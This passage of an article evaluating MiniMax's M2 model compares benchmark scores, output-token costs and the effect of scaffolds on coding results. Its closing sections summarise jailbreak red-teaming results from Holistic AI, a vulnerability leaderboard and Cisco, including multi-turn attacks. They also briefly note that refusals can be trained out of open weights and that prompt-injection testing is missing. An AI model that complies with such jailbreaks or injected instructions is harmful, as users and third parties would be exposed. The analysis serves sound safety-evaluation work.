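| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82 | 85 | 88 | 87 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78 | 80 | 83 | 85 |
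| HLE without tools (very hard expert questions) | 12.5 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 83 | 79 | 71 | 85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 36 | 38 | 45 | 43 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 72 | 54 | 57 | 73 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 61 | 69 | 66 | 76 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (simulated phone support) | 87 | 34 | 78 | 85 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 24 | 29 | 33 | 31 |
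| Intelligence Index | 61 | 57 | 63 | 69 |

M2 did best at following instructions and using tools. It beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 15 points on IFBench and by 9 on phone support, where it also narrowly beat GPT-5. It trailed both models on knowledge and science, which is unsurprising for a model built for agents. Its low score on hard command-line tasks is more concerning because MiniMax built M2 to do that work.

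M2's first place depends heavily on the phone-support test. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat M2 on seven of the ten benchmarks but was 53 points behind on that one. Without that test, DeepSeek would average 59.5 and M2 58.5. Artificial Analysis warned at the time that M2 might do worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B on some general tasks. The ranking is therefore more useful to someone who wants an agent that calls tools than to someone who wants answers about science or long documents.

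M2's score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index is not comparable with today's scores. Artificial Analysis gave MiniMax's much stronger M3 a 55 in June 2026, and its M3 page later showed 19. Artificial Analysis has evidently changed the index, so only scores from the same version of it are worth comparing.

### What M2's long answers cost

M2 used about 120 million output tokens on the index's tests, which tied it with xAI's Grok 4 for the most of any model. At $1.20 per million, that comes to:

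120 × $1.20 = $144

This leaves out the input tokens. Artificial Analysis concluded that M2 was still much cheaper to run than many leading models, but that the gap was smaller than the gap in price per token.

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. MiniMax advertised M2 at 8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's price. If M2 writes twice as many tokens as Sonnet for the same task, it costs 16% as much. It would have to write 12.5 times as many to cost the same. The speed advantage is easier to lose, because a model that generates tokens twice as fast but writes twice as many takes just as long to finish.

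MiniMax seems to have dealt with some of this in later versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted about 58 million output tokens for M2.1 and 56 million for M2.5, though the tests may have changed in between.

For people who run M2 themselves, the main cost is hardware. Artificial Analysis noted that at one byte per parameter the model fits on four NVIDIA H100 data-center processors. Willison pointed out that the 230 gigabytes of weights also fit on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. That leaves about 26 gigabytes for everything else, including the operating system and the conversation, so long agent tasks may not fit.

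### How the coding scores change with the test

Several tests of command-line work share the name "Terminal-Bench", and M2's scores on them vary widely. MiniMax reports that M2 scored 46.3 on the original version, in M2's card, and 30.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in the card for M2.1. M2 scored 24 on the "Hard" test in the Intelligence Index.

Most of the drop probably comes from harder tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the new version removed easier tasks and ones that testers could not reproduce, and tightened the instructions. Terminal-Bench (2026) later fixed faults in 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks, and most of the models it retested then scored higher. MiniMax had repaired some problems in its own copy before testing M2, so it is hard to tell how much the faults affected M2's score of 30.0.

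M2's rank also fell, from second of the eight models in MiniMax's table on the original test, behind only Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard. One likely reason is that MiniMax took the other models' scores on the original test from their developers' own reports, and those developers may have used different scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists the scaffold with each model's score because it can change the result so much. The Hard ranking is fairer because Artificial Analysis applies one method to every model.

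Time limits also affect scores. MiniMax removed them for its Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs and used Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) kept a time limit and used the Terminus 2 scaffold. Vals AI did not test M2, but its results for two other models show the size of the effect. M2.1 scored 37.1, compared with 47.9 in MiniMax's table, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.6, compared with 50.0.

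The Bash Only leaderboard provides a closer check on MiniMax's figure for the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The researchers behind the benchmark run the leaderboard and test every model with the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as giving the model a command line and a simple loop, with no special tools. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a paper on how reliably language models can grade agents, lists scores that appear to come from this leaderboard. The last row below gives the paper's figures, and the other rows are from MiniMax's model cards.

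| Scaffold | M2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2's launch figure, OpenHands-based | 69.4 | 77.2 (Anthropic's own figure) | 7.8 |
| Droid, run by MiniMax | 68.1 | 72.3 | 4.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent, run by MiniMax | 61.0 | 70.6 | 9.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent, outside run | about 61 | 71.2 | about 10 |

With the minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, M2 fixed about 40 fewer bugs than in MiniMax's headline result. MiniMax's own run with mini-SWE-agent gave almost the same score as the outside one, so the gap doesn't mean that MiniMax inflated the headline. M2 does better with a more elaborate scaffold. If mini-SWE-agent dropped the model's earlier reasoning, that could explain a little of the gap, but in MiniMax's comparison dropping it lowered the score on this benchmark by only 2.2 points.

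The common scaffold lowered some competitors' scores more than M2's. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 55.2 with it, against the 68 Z.ai reported. M2's lead over GLM-4.6 grew from 1.4 points to about 6, and its gap with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also widened. The scaffold versions differed slightly between models, so small differences in score mean little.

Scores can differ even when two testers use the same scaffold. With mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax measured M2.1 at 67.0 and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports 74.8, although their scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within a point. Vals AI sets each model's token limit to its maximum, which may help models that write a lot. A buyer should treat 61 as M2's score with a bare command line and 69 as its score with a scaffold that suits it, and should test M2 with the scaffold they plan to use.

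Newer models score far above both numbers. By September 2026, Vals AI's best result was 97.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 88.8% of the bugs for about one cent each. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the top scores are so close to the maximum.

### Weak spots and first impressions

MiniMax published less flattering figures for M2 two months after the launch, when it had a successor to promote. They are not outside tests, and MiniMax had a reason to make the old model look weak, but they cover work that the launch card left out:

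| Task | M2 | M2.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software tests (SWT-bench) | 32.8 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Long tasks with many tools (Toolathlon) | 16.7 | 43.5 | 38.9 |
| Building web apps (VIBE-Web) | 80.4 | 91.5 | 87.3 |
| Building iPhone apps (VIBE-iOS) | 39.5 | 88.0 | 81.2 |

The Toolathlon score is the most useful correction to the launch results. M2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated phone support, but scored less than half as high as Claude on Toolathlon, which tests longer and more varied tool use. A high score on one tool benchmark is evidently a poor predictor of the score on another. The two VIBE tests deserve less weight because MiniMax built them.

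Detailed accounts from named developers seem scarce. Willison called M2 "a very promising model" two days after the release and tried it on a favorite test, writing code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The bicycle came out well, though the pelican hid part of it and had three beaks. The drawing took 4,017 output tokens and would have cost just under half a cent. Willison also needed fewer than 30 lines of Python to connect M2 to a command-line program, because MiniMax's API accepts requests in Anthropic's format. This is evidence that M2 was easy to try, but one drawing can't show how the model behaves many steps into a bug fix.

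### Holistic AI's jailbreak tests

Outside tests are the only evidence of what M2 refuses. The most favorable results come from Holistic AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems. For *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI*, the company sent each of seven models about 300 prompts, which included harmful, unethical and policy-sensitive requests as well as neutral ones. It scored how often each model answered safely and how often each resisted jailbreaks.

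| Model, as Holistic AI names it | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | over 99% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT 4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | 81% | 42% |

M2 matched Claude and did far better than some other Chinese open-weight models. That gap is a good reason not to judge a model's safety by its country of origin or by whether its weights are public. It also suggests that MiniMax trained M2 to refuse harmful requests, though its documents describe no such training.

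Holistic AI does not say who or what judged the answers, and an automated judge can mistake a vague but harmful answer for a safe one. It sent neutral prompts that could have measured needless refusals, but it gives no score for them. That score matters because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety record. Holistic AI also does not say whether it ran the weights itself or used a hosted version. A host can add its own filters, so the results may not apply to someone running M2 locally.

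The company ends the article by offering its platform as protection for businesses that adopt open models, so it gains if they adopt these models and also if they worry about them. Neither interest gives it an obvious reason to favor M2 over Kimi K2.

A perfect score on a small test also leaves room for failures. If a model fails on each prompt with probability p, the chance that it passes all n prompts is:

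(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on a fraction p of jailbreak prompts, its chance of passing all n prompts in a test stays above 5% as long as p is below roughly 3/n. Holistic AI doesn't say how many of its 300 prompts were jailbreaks. If all of them were, a perfect result would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%. If only 100 were, the limit would be about 3%. Even a 1% failure rate would matter, because attackers can keep trying. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

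The *LLM Vulnerability Leaderboard* has the opposite result, a 100% attack success rate against M2. The web page is unsigned and undated, still contains placeholder text, and describes tests of 25 models while listing 88. At least eleven other models have the same 100%, so the test does little to distinguish between them. One possible explanation is that it counts a model as broken if any of several attempts works, which would be a much harder standard than Holistic AI's. The page is too weak to outweigh a test by a named company, but the contrast shows that "resisted 100% of jailbreaks" depends on which jailbreaks were used and how many tries were allowed.

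Both results are for the original model. People who have the weights can train the refusals away, so tests of the original don't show how an altered copy would behave.

### Cisco and Concordia AI

The networking company Cisco also tests how well models resist attacks, and its leaderboard includes M2. Half of each model's score comes from single prompts and half from conversations in which the attacker keeps trying over several turns. Cisco tests the models without added filters, so its results are more relevant to someone running the weights at home than tests of a filtered service.

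The conversations matter because models often resist a single prompt but comply later in the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a study of 15 closed models, argues that widely used safety benchmarks understate this risk because they send only one message. The effect varies by model. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a score of 97.3 on single prompts but 75.3 in conversations, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell less, from 97.8 to 88.8.

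Those figures can't be used to estimate M2's, but they show why M2's two scores are worth looking up separately, since a good combined score can hide a weak one. Cisco updates the leaderboard on a rolling basis. If M2 does worse there in conversations, that would not contradict Holistic AI's findings, because Holistic AI describes its test as a set of prompts, which suggests that it sent mostly single messages.

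Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, runs a platform that monitors models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025, which ended before M2 came out, so its MiniMax results concern earlier models. Later reports describe trends across many developers, which don't show how M2 itself would score. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) headlines the May report with the finding that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

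### Assessments that left M2 out

Several of the better-known safety assessments did not cover M2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models but does not appear to have published a test of M2. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes M2.1, but not M2, in its tests of hacking ability.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies, three of them Chinese, on their safety practices, but not MiniMax. The institute collected evidence until 8 November, twelve days after M2's release, so the timing did not rule out including MiniMax. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They were apparently the same eight plus the French company Mistral. Because the index grades companies, a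 good grade for MiniMax would not have shown how M2 responds to a harmful request.

Some of these gaps may exist because M2 was MiniMax's newest model for only eight weeks. Testers who started after M2.1 replaced it had little reason to go back to M2.

Outside testers also do not seem to have established how M2 handles malicious instructions in tool results. Holistic AI mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the model's input, but it describes no test in which M2 used tools. Cisco's categories cover attacks in the user's own messages.
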